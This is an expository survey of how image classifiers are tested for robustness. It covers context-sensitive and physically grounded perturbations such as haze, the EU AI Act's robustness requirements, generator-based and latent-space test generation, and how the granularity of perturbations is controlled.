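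Some perturbations, such as grease and sensor noise, are realistic but context-insensitive. A cheap sensor adds grain to a picture of anything, and a camera knocked out of line tilts every scene by the same angle. Dunn and colleagues come close to treating realism and context-sensitivity as the same property when they write that the few plausible pixel perturbations are those that represent context-sensitive changes of a kind found in the training data.

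Dusk can be simulated with or without regard to context. The simplest method is to multiply every pixel value by a constant such as 0.3. On a real street at dusk, however, drivers switch on their headlights, windows light up and the sky stays brighter than the road. To reproduce this, a tester has to know which pixels are headlights and which cars face the camera. Uniform darkening shows cars with their lights off, so a network that relies on headlights to find cars in the dark could fail this test and still do well on an actual evening. A network could also pass the test and fail at real dusk, when headlights can dazzle the camera.

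Mirroring a picture is context-insensitive, because it always moves the first column of pixels to the last, the second to the second last, and so on. But it can change the correct answer, depending on what the picture shows. A mirrored dog is still a dog, but a keep-left sign becomes a keep-right sign. Mirroring an empty bend also reverses the correct answer for a network that steers. So even with the simplest filter, a tester may need to look at the objects to decide whether the change is label-preserving. Mirroring only the sign is context-sensitive, because the tester must first find it.

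Suppose a tester draws a shadow in the shape of the parked van, but on the sunny side. The change is context-sensitive because it depends on the van's outline and position, but it is physically impossible unless there is a second light. Kar and colleagues avoid impossible shadows by placing a light source at a random position outside the camera's view and computing the shadows from a three-dimensional model of the scene. Each new shadow therefore has a source, even if a viewer can't locate it.

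An impossible shadow can still be a useful test. If a network mistakes it for a kerb, the developer learns that dark edges on the road can mislead the network, and a shadow that could really occur may well do the same.

### The place of use

"Context" can also mean the setting where a system will operate, which has little to do with how a perturbation is computed. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) calls haze, blur and changes in contrast "contextually relevant", and computes haze with the flat formula, under the stated assumption that it is uniform. This haze is context-insensitive by the grey-patch test, yet relevant to a camera that reads road signs. SEFAR, by Mozumder and colleagues, ties relevance to a stated requirement for the system.

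Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of this sense in *Lost in Vagueness*. They start from the intuitive idea that a model is robust when small changes in input cause small changes in output, but object that this leaves open which changes count as small and which outputs matter. To address this, they divide the problem into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what".

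"Robustness of what" is the aspect of performance that must stay stable. Their examples are a filter that selects safe videos for children and a system that detects shoplifters. The video filter needs high precision, meaning that nearly everything it lets through is harmless, even if it blocks many harmless videos. A shop may prefer high recall, meaning that the system catches most shoplifters, even if it raises false alerts. Haze could leave a car's recall for pedestrians unchanged while tripling the number of times it brakes unnecessarily. Whether that car is robust to haze depends on whether the tester measures recall or unnecessary braking.

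"Robustness to what" is the set of perturbations the system must withstand. Tamponi and colleagues name three drivers that shape this set and the choice of tests:

- The use case covers the field of application, the task and the surroundings. A system that reads CT scans may have to cope with different scanners and radiation doses.
- The data matter through their amount, quality and type. Pictures suffer from noise and weather, text from typing errors.
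- The model matters because different designs have different weaknesses. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

The model seems out of place in this list. Haze on a road is equally thick for every network, so the conditions a car must withstand should not depend on its network's design. If they did, a developer could avoid some required tests by switching designs. Knowing the model is useful more narrowly, for deciding where to search hardest for failures.

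Tamponi and colleagues illustrate their case with two medical classifiers of the same general type. One detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it with six adversarial attacks at three strengths each. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on images from the United States. The comparison shows how much robustness tests can differ. It is weaker evidence that the two systems needed different tests, because the kidney classifier's training and test slides also came from different sources, so a test for distribution shift would have suited it too.

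### Article 15 and its standards

This matters legally because Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems with an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Tamponi and colleagues complain that Article 15 sets no metrics or thresholds, so providers cannot tell what to demonstrate or how.

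Some vagueness in the Act itself is easy to defend, because the same article covers systems that read X-rays and systems that sort job applications, and a maximum haze density would make no sense for either. (For cars, the Act mostly defers to the separate EU rules on vehicle approval.) Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details. They are voluntary, but a provider who follows them is legally presumed to have complied. Tamponi and colleagues direct their main criticism at these standards.

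As of late 2025, the EU had adopted only one international standard on robustness, a technical report called CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1. It gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess neural networks. It describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no real system could literally do. A second part, on formal methods, existed internationally but not yet as a European standard. A third part, on adversarial robustness and distribution shift, was still being planned.

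JTC 21, the European committee responsible for AI standards, had published 15 items and was working on 25 more. It had missed its deadline of 30 April 2025 and expected to finish in early 2026. Tamponi and colleagues doubted that the planned documents would be specific enough.

The committee's instructions are hard to reconcile. The European Commission formally asked for verifiable technical specifications, with provisions for particular uses where relevant and at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from. In a report, the Commission's Joint Research Centre called for a small number of general requirements that are still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible.

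Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for terms and principles, and more detailed standards for each field. Each field would have an exhaustive taxonomy of perturbations, and a shared repository would let providers suggest new tests between official revisions. An exhaustive taxonomy is too much to expect, for the same reason that nobody can list every factor in a street scene, and Tamponi and colleagues later say that identifying all possible risks is unrealistic. The repository is more promising because someone could add a test for a new kind of failure soon after the first incident.

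### Can others repeat the test?

Fixed filters are a sensible choice for such a standard because they are easy to reproduce. Two laboratories that use the same formula, number and list of pictures for a flat haze test will get identical pixels. Depth-aware haze also needs a depth map, and different laboratories may have different ones. With the stereo cameras described above, a one-pixel error in the shift barely affects an object 10 metres away. At 100 metres, the same error puts the object at 75 or 150 metres, so it keeps 22% or 5% of its light instead of 14%. Changes to an object's shape are even harder to reproduce, because they may depend on a particular generator and on people who check the labels.

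Part of this objection has a practical answer. Kar and colleagues released their code with adjustable settings and about a million altered pictures at five strengths, so anyone who uses those pictures runs the same test. The extra computation is modest. Depth-aware defocus took 0.87 seconds for 128 small pictures, compared with 0.54 seconds for the flat version. NRTK also provides a ready-made *Haze Simulation Module*, which uses a depth map and an estimate of the sky's colour. Its documentation recommends it for early screening and does not claim that it models the full physics of the atmosphere.

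A missing depth map is less of an obstacle than it used to be, because a network can estimate depth from a single photograph. Kar and colleagues made 1,280 altered pictures twice, once with true depth and once with estimated depth, and compared a network's errors on the two versions. The correlation was 0.90 for near focus, 0.78 for fog and 0.69 for far focus. Squaring these values shows that the two versions share 81%, 61% and 48% of the variation in errors, respectively. That is probably good enough to compare the average performance of two networks, but it is too loose to decide whether a network passes a test on one particular picture of a distant pedestrian.

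A developer could photograph real haze instead of simulating it, but Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan note in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems* that the cost of having people label real pictures keeps hand-made test sets small.

The better reply is that the same flat-filter setting can represent different densities of haze in different pictures. Removing half of every pixel's light corresponds to β = 0.069 per metre if everything in the picture is 10 metres away, but to a tenth of that density, β = 0.0069, if everything is 100 metres away. A density of 0.02 per metre describes the same weather in every picture, and one can measure it outdoors. A regulator who wants cars to cope with a certain density of haze can therefore specify it with a value of β, but not with a flat-filter setting.

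Setting the number is a separate problem that also affects fixed filters. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) observe that nobody has systematically defined which image changes count as small, and propose basing the requirement on human perception. For haze, one could show people pictures with increasingly dense haze, record the density at which they stop recognising pedestrians, and require the network to do at least as well as people up to that density.

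This reply works for haze and defocus because both have physical units. It is much weaker for changes to objects. A tester can say that a table became 20 centimetres longer, but there is no agreed unit for a slightly flatter volcano or a rougher brick wall. The size of a change inside a generator can't serve as that unit, because the same number may mean something else in another generator. Publishing the altered pictures lets others repeat the test on those pictures, but not on their own pictures.

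## Producing changes by perturbing a generator's activations

A formula from physics can add haze to an image, but nobody has written one that makes a volcano flatter or the sky over a castle cloudier. A generator can make both changes because the photographs it was trained on varied in those ways. In 2020, Dunn and colleagues made such changes by altering a generator's activations partway through producing an image, then running the remaining layers.

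One example starts from a picture of a volcano. The altered version has a darker sky, erupting lava, a new rocky outcrop in the foreground and a slightly flatter cone. It still shows a volcano, but the classifier under test labels it a goldfish.

### Adding numbers inside the generator

In a generator g = gₙ ∘ … ∘ g₁, layer i turns the activations aᵢ₋₁ into gᵢ(aᵢ₋₁). The method adds a tensor pᵢ, a grid of numbers with one entry per activation, before the next layer receives the result:

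aᵢ = gᵢ(aᵢ₋₁) + pᵢ ⊙ σᵢ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The tensor σᵢ holds the measured standard deviation of each activation, which is how much that activation typically varies from picture to picture. Another tensor, p₀, changes the random input z. When every p is zero, the generator produces the original picture.

For most of their experiments, Dunn and colleagues used BigGAN, a conditional generator trained on ImageNet, and split it into 18 layers. Changes to the early layers tend to alter whole objects, and changes to the late ones tend to alter texture.

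Suppose a single activation sets the brightness of the sky, and later layers copy it into 100,000 pixel values. Adding 0.1 to the activation raises all of those values by 0.1, and the tester does not have to mark where the sky is. The change has an L2 norm of 0.1 over activations but about 32 (0.1 × √100,000) over pixel values. Real generators rarely have an activation that controls one feature this directly, and the method usually changes many activations at once.

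Scaling by σᵢ is necessary because activations have very different ranges. Suppose one activation usually stays between −1 and 1 and another between −0.1 and 0.1, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05. Adding 0.2 to both moves the first by 0.4 standard deviations, an ordinary amount, but moves the second by four, to a value that later layers rarely received in training. With scaling, an entry of 0.4 in p adds 0.2 to the first activation and only 0.02 to the second.

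The entries of p are therefore in units of standard deviations. The perturbation magnitude is the Euclidean norm of all these entries together, so a magnitude of 4 could mean that one activation moved by four standard deviations or that 1,600 activations each moved by a tenth of a standard deviation.

Scaling by σᵢ can still produce strange pictures, because σᵢ measures only how much each activation varies by itself, and neighbouring activations tend to rise and fall together. Many modest changes can therefore add up to a combination that the generator would never produce without perturbation. Dunn and colleagues did not refine the scaling further, arguing that it is good enough because people could still recognise most of the altered pictures.

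The point in a layer where changes are added also matters. Many networks contain ReLU steps, which replace negative numbers with zero. In a small generator of handwritten digits, Dunn and colleagues added their changes before these steps. Adding them afterwards could have produced negative activations, which the next layer had never received.

### The search for a chosen wrong answer

The tester picks a wrong label t at random, such as goldfish, and searches for a perturbation p that makes the classifier f choose it. This target is demanding, but a classifier that can be made to choose any label has a more serious weakness than one that makes understandable mistakes, such as taking a volcano for an alp.

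The search tries to lower the loss

ℓ(f(x), t) = maxⱼ f(x)ⱼ − f(x)ₜ

which is the highest score of any class minus the score of the target. If volcano scores 9, alp 6 and goldfish 1, the loss is 9 − 1 = 8. Suppose a change brings these scores to 5, 6 and 4. The classifier now answers "alp", which is already wrong, but the loss is still 6 − 4 = 2. It reaches zero only when no class scores higher than goldfish.

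The generator and the classifier together form one long differentiable function, so a computer can calculate the gradient of the loss for every entry of p, just as adversarial training does for every pixel value. The full procedure is:

1. Generate a picture of a known class y with every entry of p at zero. Skip it if the classifier does not answer y.
2. Compute the gradient and adjust p with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each entry, at a learning rate of 0.03.
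3. If the norm of p exceeds the current bound, shrink all its entries in proportion until the norm equals the bound.
4. Stop if the classifier answers t. Otherwise multiply the bound by 1.03, add 0.1 and return to step 2.

The bound starts at 1. After k updates it equals 4.33 × 1.03ᵏ − 3.33, which gives these values:

| Updates | Bound on the norm of p |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 25 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 15.7 |
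| 75 | 36.4 |
| 100 | 79.9 |

A search typically took on the order of 100 updates and one minute on a single graphics processor.

Without the bound, the first update could be very large. Adam's first step changes each entry by about the learning rate, so with a learning rate of 0.03 and a million entries, the norm would jump to about 0.03 × √1,000,000 = 30. The classifier might well give the wrong answer then, but the tester would not learn that a change with norm 5 could have caused the same error.

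Relaxing the bound slowly limits how far the search overshoots the smallest change that fools the classifier, and gives it more time to find the right direction. Suppose that smallest change has a magnitude of 10. The bound first passes 10 at the 39th update, when it is about 10.4, so a search that has found the right direction by then overshoots by only 4%. If the bound doubled each time, it would go from 8 to 16 at the fourth update, so the search could overshoot by 60% and would have very little time to find the right direction. Dunn and colleagues chose 1.03 and 0.1 after a little manual experimentation, as a compromise between small changes and computing time.

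### Magnitudes and curves

The first result for each picture is the smallest magnitude at which the search caused the chosen error. For ResNet50, a widely used classifier, the average was 4.2 when the search could change every layer of the generator. A higher figure suggests a more robust classifier if the generator and the set of altered layers are the same.

This is the smallest magnitude found, but a smaller one may exist. Gradient searches can get stuck, and some classifiers may be harder to search than others without being more robust. This magnitude is therefore an upper limit on the change a classifier will always withstand.

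The second result is a curve that gives, for each magnitude m, the share of pictures for which the search found a successful change of magnitude m or less. Suppose a tester tries five pictures. Four have successful changes, of magnitudes 3, 5, 8 and 20, and the change to the fifth is unsuccessful because it makes the object unrecognisable. The curve reaches 20% at magnitude 3, 40% at 5, 60% at 8 and 80% at 20, and stays there.

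A steep curve means small changes are enough to fool the classifier on many pictures. The curve is more informative than an average, which in this example is 9 even though three of the four successful changes were smaller. However, the curve may overstate the classifier's robustness on the fifth picture. Dunn and colleagues count such a picture as one for which they found no suitable change, but another change might have fooled the classifier and left the object intact.

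### Five judges

A conditional generator sometimes produces an image that doesn't show the requested class, and a large change can turn a volcano into something else. Five independent judges therefore voted on the images. Each judge first saw the original and chose one of four descriptions: it shows the named class, shows something else, is unclear, or shows nothing meaningful. Judges who didn't know what a class looked like, such as a redshank, could click a button to open a web image search.

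Each judge saw the altered picture only after accepting the original. If a majority rejected the original, Dunn and colleagues dropped the pair. Otherwise, the judges who had accepted it voted on the altered picture, and the error counted against the classifier only if a majority of them still saw the same class. Between 95 and 161 pairs remained for each combination of classifier and altered layers.

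The generated images did not have to look like real photographs. Dunn and colleagues argue in their 2021 paper that a classifier is using the wrong evidence if it recognises an unrealistic palace and then calls it a castle because clouds have appeared. This is a fair defence of using such images to find faults, but it is less convincing when the aim is to estimate how often a classifier will fail on real photographs.

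If three of the five judges accept the original, only two votes are needed to pass the altered version. The judges also saw the two pictures side by side, which may have inclined them to see the same object in both. Showing the altered pictures alone to new judges would be a stricter test.

### A cap instead of judges

Dunn and colleagues also describe a version that takes less effort because it needs no judges. The tester sets a maximum magnitude and assumes that any smaller change leaves the class intact. Lowering the maximum excludes more images whose correct answer has changed, but it also excludes more genuine failures that need larger changes.

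Their follow-up paper relies on the earlier human judgments that about 80% of the generated tests kept their original class. If that share holds, about 40 of every 200 reported failures are false alarms. The tester can reduce false alarms by tightening the limit, but each test then takes longer to find.

An error rate of 20% is tolerable for showing that a classifier has faults, but it is a bigger problem when comparing two classifiers. The more robust classifier needs larger changes before it makes a mistake, which are more likely to destroy the object, so a greater share of its recorded errors will probably be false.

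Some tasks avoid this problem. In a smaller experiment with generated faces, Dunn and colleagues searched for changes that made a classifier assign ten attributes at once, including both "goatee" and "no beard". No face has both, so at least one of the ten attributes must be wrong whatever the picture shows. The researchers inspected the faces themselves, without independent judges.

### Faults built in on purpose

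When a classifier mislabels an altered picture, the underlying fault is often hard to identify. Dunn and colleagues (2021) therefore built known faults into classifiers and checked whether the generated tests revealed them.

They trained one classifier to tell castles from palaces by the sky. They collected pictures of both buildings and labelled each one "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy, whichever building it showed. To confirm that the classifier had learned this false rule, they tested it on two small held-out sets, one that followed the rule and one that broke it. They introduced seven other faults in the same way, each with a few hundred hand-picked pictures.

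The search was simpler than the 2020 version. It changed only the first six of the generator's 18 layers, and it started from zero and followed the gradient without a gradually relaxed bound. It stopped only when the wrong label led all others by a set margin c, using the loss

maxⱼ≠ₜ f(x)ⱼ − f(x)ₜ + c

which falls below zero when the target's lead exceeds c. A test took 0.8 minutes on average. Dunn and colleagues generated 200 for each classifier, half in each direction, and compared the pictures by eye. When a palace became a "castle", for example, they recorded whether the sky had become noticeably cloudier.

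| First class and its false cue | Second class and its false cue | Tests revealing the fault, first to second | Second to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, snow | Husky, grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace, clear sky | Castle, cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Screen, switched on | Monitor, switched off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver, sloping down | Ballpoint pen, sloping up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug, handle on the right | Cup, handle on the left | 15% | 16% |
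| Alp, strong colours | Volcano, weak colours | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd, tongue in | Golden retriever, tongue out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange, with leaves | Lemon, without leaves | 69% | 11% |

The method revealed all eight faults at least some of the time, even though the search was designed only to cause errors and used no information about the false cues. Dunn and colleagues suggest that where the figures are low, the classifier may have learned a different shortcut from the one they intended, or the generator may be bad at making the relevant change.

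The paper gives no baseline for these percentages, and they need one. If castles in BigGAN's pictures usually have cloudier skies than palaces, a search that makes a palace more castle-like might add clouds even when the classifier ignores them. Repeating the count on a classifier without the built-in fault would show how much of the 67% comes from the fault. The people counting also knew which fault they were looking for. A developer who didn't know about it would have to notice the clouds unprompted, which is plausible at 67% but much less likely at 9%.

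Dunn and colleagues put the figure for existing methods at 0%, but they inferred this from what those methods can do and did not run any of them on the eight classifiers. The argument is strong for methods that make small pixel changes. Testers usually limit the L2 norm of such changes to about 3 on ImageNet, which is too small to cover a clear sky with clouds. In a sample of 1,000 starting pictures, all the generator's changes were far larger than this limit.

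The argument is weaker for fixed filters. Mirroring a picture moves a mug's handle from right to left and turns a downward slope into an upward one, so it should directly expose both of those faults, the two on which the generator did worst. A filter that weakens colours should expose the classifier that tells alps from volcanoes by colour strength. However, a tester would have to guess the fault in advance to think of trying these filters, which the generator does not require. There is also no standard filter that puts a dog's tongue out or replaces snow with grass.

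The same method worked on EfficientNet-B4, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers at the time. It produced at least 200 failing tests for each class pair, but the images suggested no simple rule like the one about the sky. Dunn and colleagues think that ordinary classifiers mostly rely on features that people have no names for. If so, a developer may have hundreds of failing tests without knowing what to fix.

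To check whether these failures had the same cause as failures under pixel changes, they ran both kinds of test on two pixel-robust classifiers. If adversarial training had fixed a shared fault, both kinds should have become about equally harmless. On tests originally made for EfficientNet, the two classifiers classified 56% and 53% of the pixel tests correctly, but only 27% and 24% of the generator tests. These classifiers score 58% and 55% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the pixel changes had lost nearly all their effect.

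Some of the generator tests no longer showed the original class, which makes the low scores look worse than they are. If only 80% of the pictures kept their class, the correction would raise the 27% score to at most 27/80, or 34%, which is still far below 56%. For tests made for ResNet50, the gap was smaller (25% and 22% against 36% and 32%), and the same correction raises the generator scores to about 31% and 28%. The evidence for separate faults is therefore good for EfficientNet but weak for ResNet50.

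### What the generator leaves out

Generators often fail to learn some of the variation in their training data, a problem called mode dropping. For the orange and lemon classifier, the search often removed the leaves around an orange but rarely added leaves around a lemon, probably because BigGAN seldom generates lemons that way. A classifier that failed only on lemons among leaves would therefore do well in this test.

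A better generator would help, and Dunn and colleagues point out that their method does not depend on any particular kind. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and Stocco, 2024) compared three kinds, using 364 human evaluations, and found that the choice affects the results. On complex images like those in ImageNet, diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, produced more valid images that caused errors than the other two kinds did.

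Some changes may be impossible to express through activations. A generator trained only on dry streets is unlikely to have learned anything that produces flood water. In principle, the last tensor pₙ could still add a flood, because it acts directly on the pixels and could turn any image into any other. But this would take a very large change, and the search stops at the first small one that causes the error.

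The method also needs the classifier's gradients, so car makers cannot run the search on a purchased perception system if they can only submit images and read the outputs. They could generate tests against a similar classifier and hope the tests transfer, as most of those made for EfficientNet did to the pixel-robust classifiers.

The method is also limited because every test starts from a generated image. An investigator who has the last camera frame before a crash, for example, cannot directly test which small changes to that frame would have altered the outcome. She could search for an input z from which the generator produces a similar image, but the test would leave out any detail that the generator cannot reproduce.

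Finally, the search changes many features at once. The sky, the lava, the outcrop and the volcano's slope all changed, and the altered picture alone does not show which change misled the classifier. Dunn and colleagues warn against relying on the method by itself.

### Latent-space testing in 2026

Testers call the space of a generator's internal values its latent space. Newer tools explore it without gradients, and some can start from real images.

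*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) introduces Mimicry, a tool that needs only the classifier's scores. It uses StyleGAN, a generator that first turns its random input into an intermediate list of numbers w, with a separate part for each layer. Mimicry generates an image of one class, finds which class the classifier ranks second for it, and generates an image of that class too. It then blends the two images' lists layer by layer using w′ = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w_g, where w₀ comes from the first image and w_g from the second. An evolutionary search adjusts the weights κ until the classifier gives the two classes nearly equal scores.

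*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, June 2026) presents LATTE, which replaces this search with a single step. LATTE takes a real picture, the seed, and a second picture from another class, the anchor. An encoder turns both into latent representations. By default, LATTE moves the seed's representation 30% of the way towards the anchor's. It then replaces each piece of the shifted representation with the nearest entry in a learned list of 512, and decodes the result into a new picture. The list is meant to keep the result close to pictures that the decoder can generate well.

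Duan and colleagues compared LATTE with Mimicry and with SINVAD, an older latent-space tool, using 100 seeds that the classifier had labelled correctly. The results for ResNet50 on ImageNet were:

| Tool | Changed predictions | Time in seconds | Average drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINVAD | 815 | 72.3 | 0.093 |
| Mimicry | 5,429 | 198.4 | 0.114 |
| LATTE | 6,284 | 51.3 | 0.066 |

Drift is the distance between the seed and the altered picture, as measured by DINOv2, a separate network that summarises what a picture shows. The drift figures are averages for ImageNet. LATTE changed 16% more predictions than Mimicry in about a quarter of the time, and its pictures stayed closer to the seeds. It changed at least one prediction for every seed, compared with 98% of seeds for Mimicry and 42% for SINVAD.

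These counts cannot serve as failure rates because Duan and colleagues give the number of tests as 10,000 in total in one place and 10,000 per seed in others. The second reading would make the rate a hundred times lower. LATTE's count for LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, also varies within the paper, from 2,875 changed predictions in the main comparison to over 4,300 in a later experiment at the same default setting. This difference is larger than LATTE's lead over Mimicry, which had 2,314 on that classifier.

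A more basic difficulty is deciding which changed predictions are failures. Duan and colleagues count them all, but state that a changed prediction need not be an error. No person checked whether the altered pictures still showed the original class. This matters because the tool deliberately moves a picture towards another class, and a 4 that is three tenths of the way to a 9 may be ambiguous. Encoding and decoding a picture can also blur it enough to change the prediction without any move towards an anchor. A run with a move of zero would measure that effect, but the smallest move they report is one tenth of the way.

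Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, did use human judges in a study from February. They wanted to know how far a common setting called truncation improves the generated tests. Truncation pulls the intermediate numbers towards their average w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

At ψ = 1, nothing changes. If a number is 2.0 and its average is 0.5, then ψ = 0.6 brings it to 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.4. Moving the numbers toward their averages makes the pictures more typical of their class and less varied.

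A method based on Mimicry generated 25 handwritten digits for each truncation setting, all close to the point where a classifier changes its answer. Two people then decided together whether each picture was a valid example of its class. Of the 25 pictures, 11 were valid without truncation, 20 at ψ = 0.6 and 17 at ψ = 0.5. The improvement from 11 to 20 is probably real, but with so few pictures, the difference between 20 and 17 could easily be due to chance. The average perceptual distance between valid pictures, a measure of variety, fell from 0.194 without truncation to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6.

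Merabishvili and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which lowers ψ for each starting point only until the picture becomes usable. It produced 15 valid digits from 161 starting points, or one for every 11, compared with one for every 23 at a fixed ψ of 0.6 and one for every 46 without truncation. But on CIFAR-10, the adaptive version needed about 20 starting points per valid picture, while a fixed ψ of 0.5 needed only 7. The paper's "fault rate" is the number of valid pictures divided by the number of starting points, so it measures how productive the generator is, not how often the classifier fails.

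Truncation can cause errors without any blending. On a set of small pictures of clothing, lowering ψ until the classifier's output changed gave 25 valid failures from 93 starting points. These failures are a little surprising, since lowering ψ makes a picture more typical. But truncation also removes unusual pictures from a generator that already leaves some out, which works against one purpose of these tests.

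Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, split a generator in two, g = g₂ ∘ g₁, and insert a layer of named attributes between the halves. For pictures of birds, they use 15 attributes by default. When testers flip one, they know which attribute they changed, unlike in the volcano example. The test again counts changed predictions without a human check, which is risky for birds because a different plumage colour can mean a different species.

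Human checks on these tools have been small, but their results justify caution about the large counts. In the February study, two people rejected 14 of the 25 untruncated digits, though all 25 had passed an automatic screening. Nobody has run a similar human check on the thousands of changed predictions from LATTE. Its short moves may keep a larger share of them valid, and having five people judge a few hundred pictures would be enough to find out.

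## How granularity is defined and controlled

Testers control the granularity, or scope, of a change in at least four ways. They choose which layers of a generator to alter, which spatial frequencies to add, which region of the image to edit, or how specific a description of the change to give. These scales often agree, but a change can be coarse on one and fine on another. For example, a checkerboard that alternates from one pixel to the next across a whole photograph covers the largest possible region at the highest possible spatial frequency. A claim that a network is "robust to fine-grained changes" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester names the scale.

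### Depth in the generator

Dunn and colleagues (2020) divided BigGAN's 18 layers into the first six, the middle six and the last six, and let the search change one group at a time.

Early layers affect whole objects and late layers affect texture partly because a cell in an early layer's grid corresponds to a larger area of the image. The generator that Dunn and colleagues used for faces starts from a 4×4 grid of activations and doubles it seven times to reach 512×512 pixels. One cell of the first grid corresponds to a block of 128×128 pixels, a sixteenth of the picture, while one cell of the 256×256 grid corresponds to a block of 2×2 pixels.

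A change also spreads beyond its block. Each doubling is followed by two 3×3 convolutions, operations that compute each new value from a cell and its eight neighbours, so each convolution can carry a change one cell further in every direction. If the affected patch is w cells wide before a doubling, it can be 2w + 4 cells wide after the two convolutions. For one altered cell near the middle of the grid, this gives:

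| Grid containing the cell | Matching block in pixels | Furthest spread in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 128×128 | 510×510 |
| 16×16 | 32×32 | 156×156 |
| 64×64 | 8×8 | 36×36 |
| 256×256 | 2×2 | 6×6 |

These are upper limits, and the effect usually fades towards the edge of the patch. Even so, a change to one cell of the first grid can reach almost the whole picture.

Depth limits how small a piece the tester can change separately, but not how large the total change can be. For example, raising every activation in a late layer could darken the entire frame.

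We also can't tell from geometry which features a layer holds. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) investigated this with generators trained on rooms and churches. They studied individual units. A unit is one channel of a layer and produces its own small grid of activations. They enlarged that grid to the size of the picture, marked where the activation was high, and compared the marked area with the area that a separate network had labelled as, say, a table. The score is the overlap divided by the total area the two cover together. If a unit marks 300 pixels, the table covers 400 and they share 200, the score is 200/500 = 0.4. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, which varied in colour, material and viewpoint.

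In a living-room generator with 14 convolutional layers, almost no unit in the first layer matched any object. Units matched the widest variety of objects in layers 4 to 6, and from layer 10 on they mostly matched materials, edges and colours. The usual summary, that early layers control shape and late ones texture, is therefore too simple for the first layer. Dunn and colleagues cite this work to explain why they expect high-level features in early layers, but a BigGAN layer is a block of several convolutions, so layer numbers don't correspond between the two networks.

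A unit might match tables without causing them to appear, so Bau and colleagues also switched units off. Setting 20 of a layer's 512 units to zero removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, depending on which 20 they chose. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared. They suspect that the generator had not learned to represent a conference room without chairs. If so, a tester who picks the right layer for objects may still be unable to remove the chairs.

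### Spatial frequency

A row of four pixels with brightness (0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4) is a flat grey of 0.5 plus a ripple of 0.1 that changes sign at every pixel, the highest frequency a row of pixels can hold. The row (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4) is the same grey plus a slower ripple. The two ripples differ in frequency but have the same L2 norm of 0.2, so the norm cannot be used to distinguish them.

The Fourier transform splits any picture into waves like these, running in every direction. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, such as a bright sky above a dark road. High frequencies carry fine texture and help make edges sharp.

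Classifiers can use both low and high spatial frequencies. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered images. Accuracy was above 30% on images that kept only the lowest frequencies and looked like blobs of colour. It was above 50% on images that kept only high frequencies and were nearly invisible to people.

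They then mapped how sensitive a network is to each frequency:

1. Make a picture of a single wave, with one frequency and one direction, and scale it to an L2 norm of 1.
2. Multiply the wave by a fixed size and, at random, by 1 or −1. Add it to a test picture, treating each colour channel separately.
3. Do this for many test pictures and record the classifier's error rate.
4. Colour one point of the map according to that error rate, then move on to the next wave.

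Yin and colleagues used 1,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 test set and perturbations with a norm of 4. If that norm applies to each colour channel, a typical pixel value changes by 4/√1,024 = 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easy to see.

The maps cover three versions of the same network: one with ordinary training, one with noise augmentation (random noise of varying strength added to the training pictures), and one with adversarial training. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise augmentation and adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest.

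A second test used random noise with a fixed norm of 8, confined to a band of frequencies. On noise in a narrow band around the lowest frequency, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two. On high-frequency noise, the other two did far better.

The same trade-off appears, less clearly, on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the Common Corruptions filters to CIFAR-10. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over five severities. Fog and loss of contrast are mostly low-frequency changes, while shot noise, the grain in a picture taken in poor light, has much more high-frequency content. AutoAugment is a method of training on a varied mixture of image transformations.

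| Test pictures | Ordinary | Noise augmentation | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 filters | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

Noise augmentation raised accuracy by about 25 points on shot noise and lowered it by about 25 on low contrast. The evidence against adversarial training is more mixed. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 17 points on fog but by only 5 on low contrast, less than the 9-point drop on unaltered pictures. Yin and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which it reduced accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 85.66% to 55.29%.

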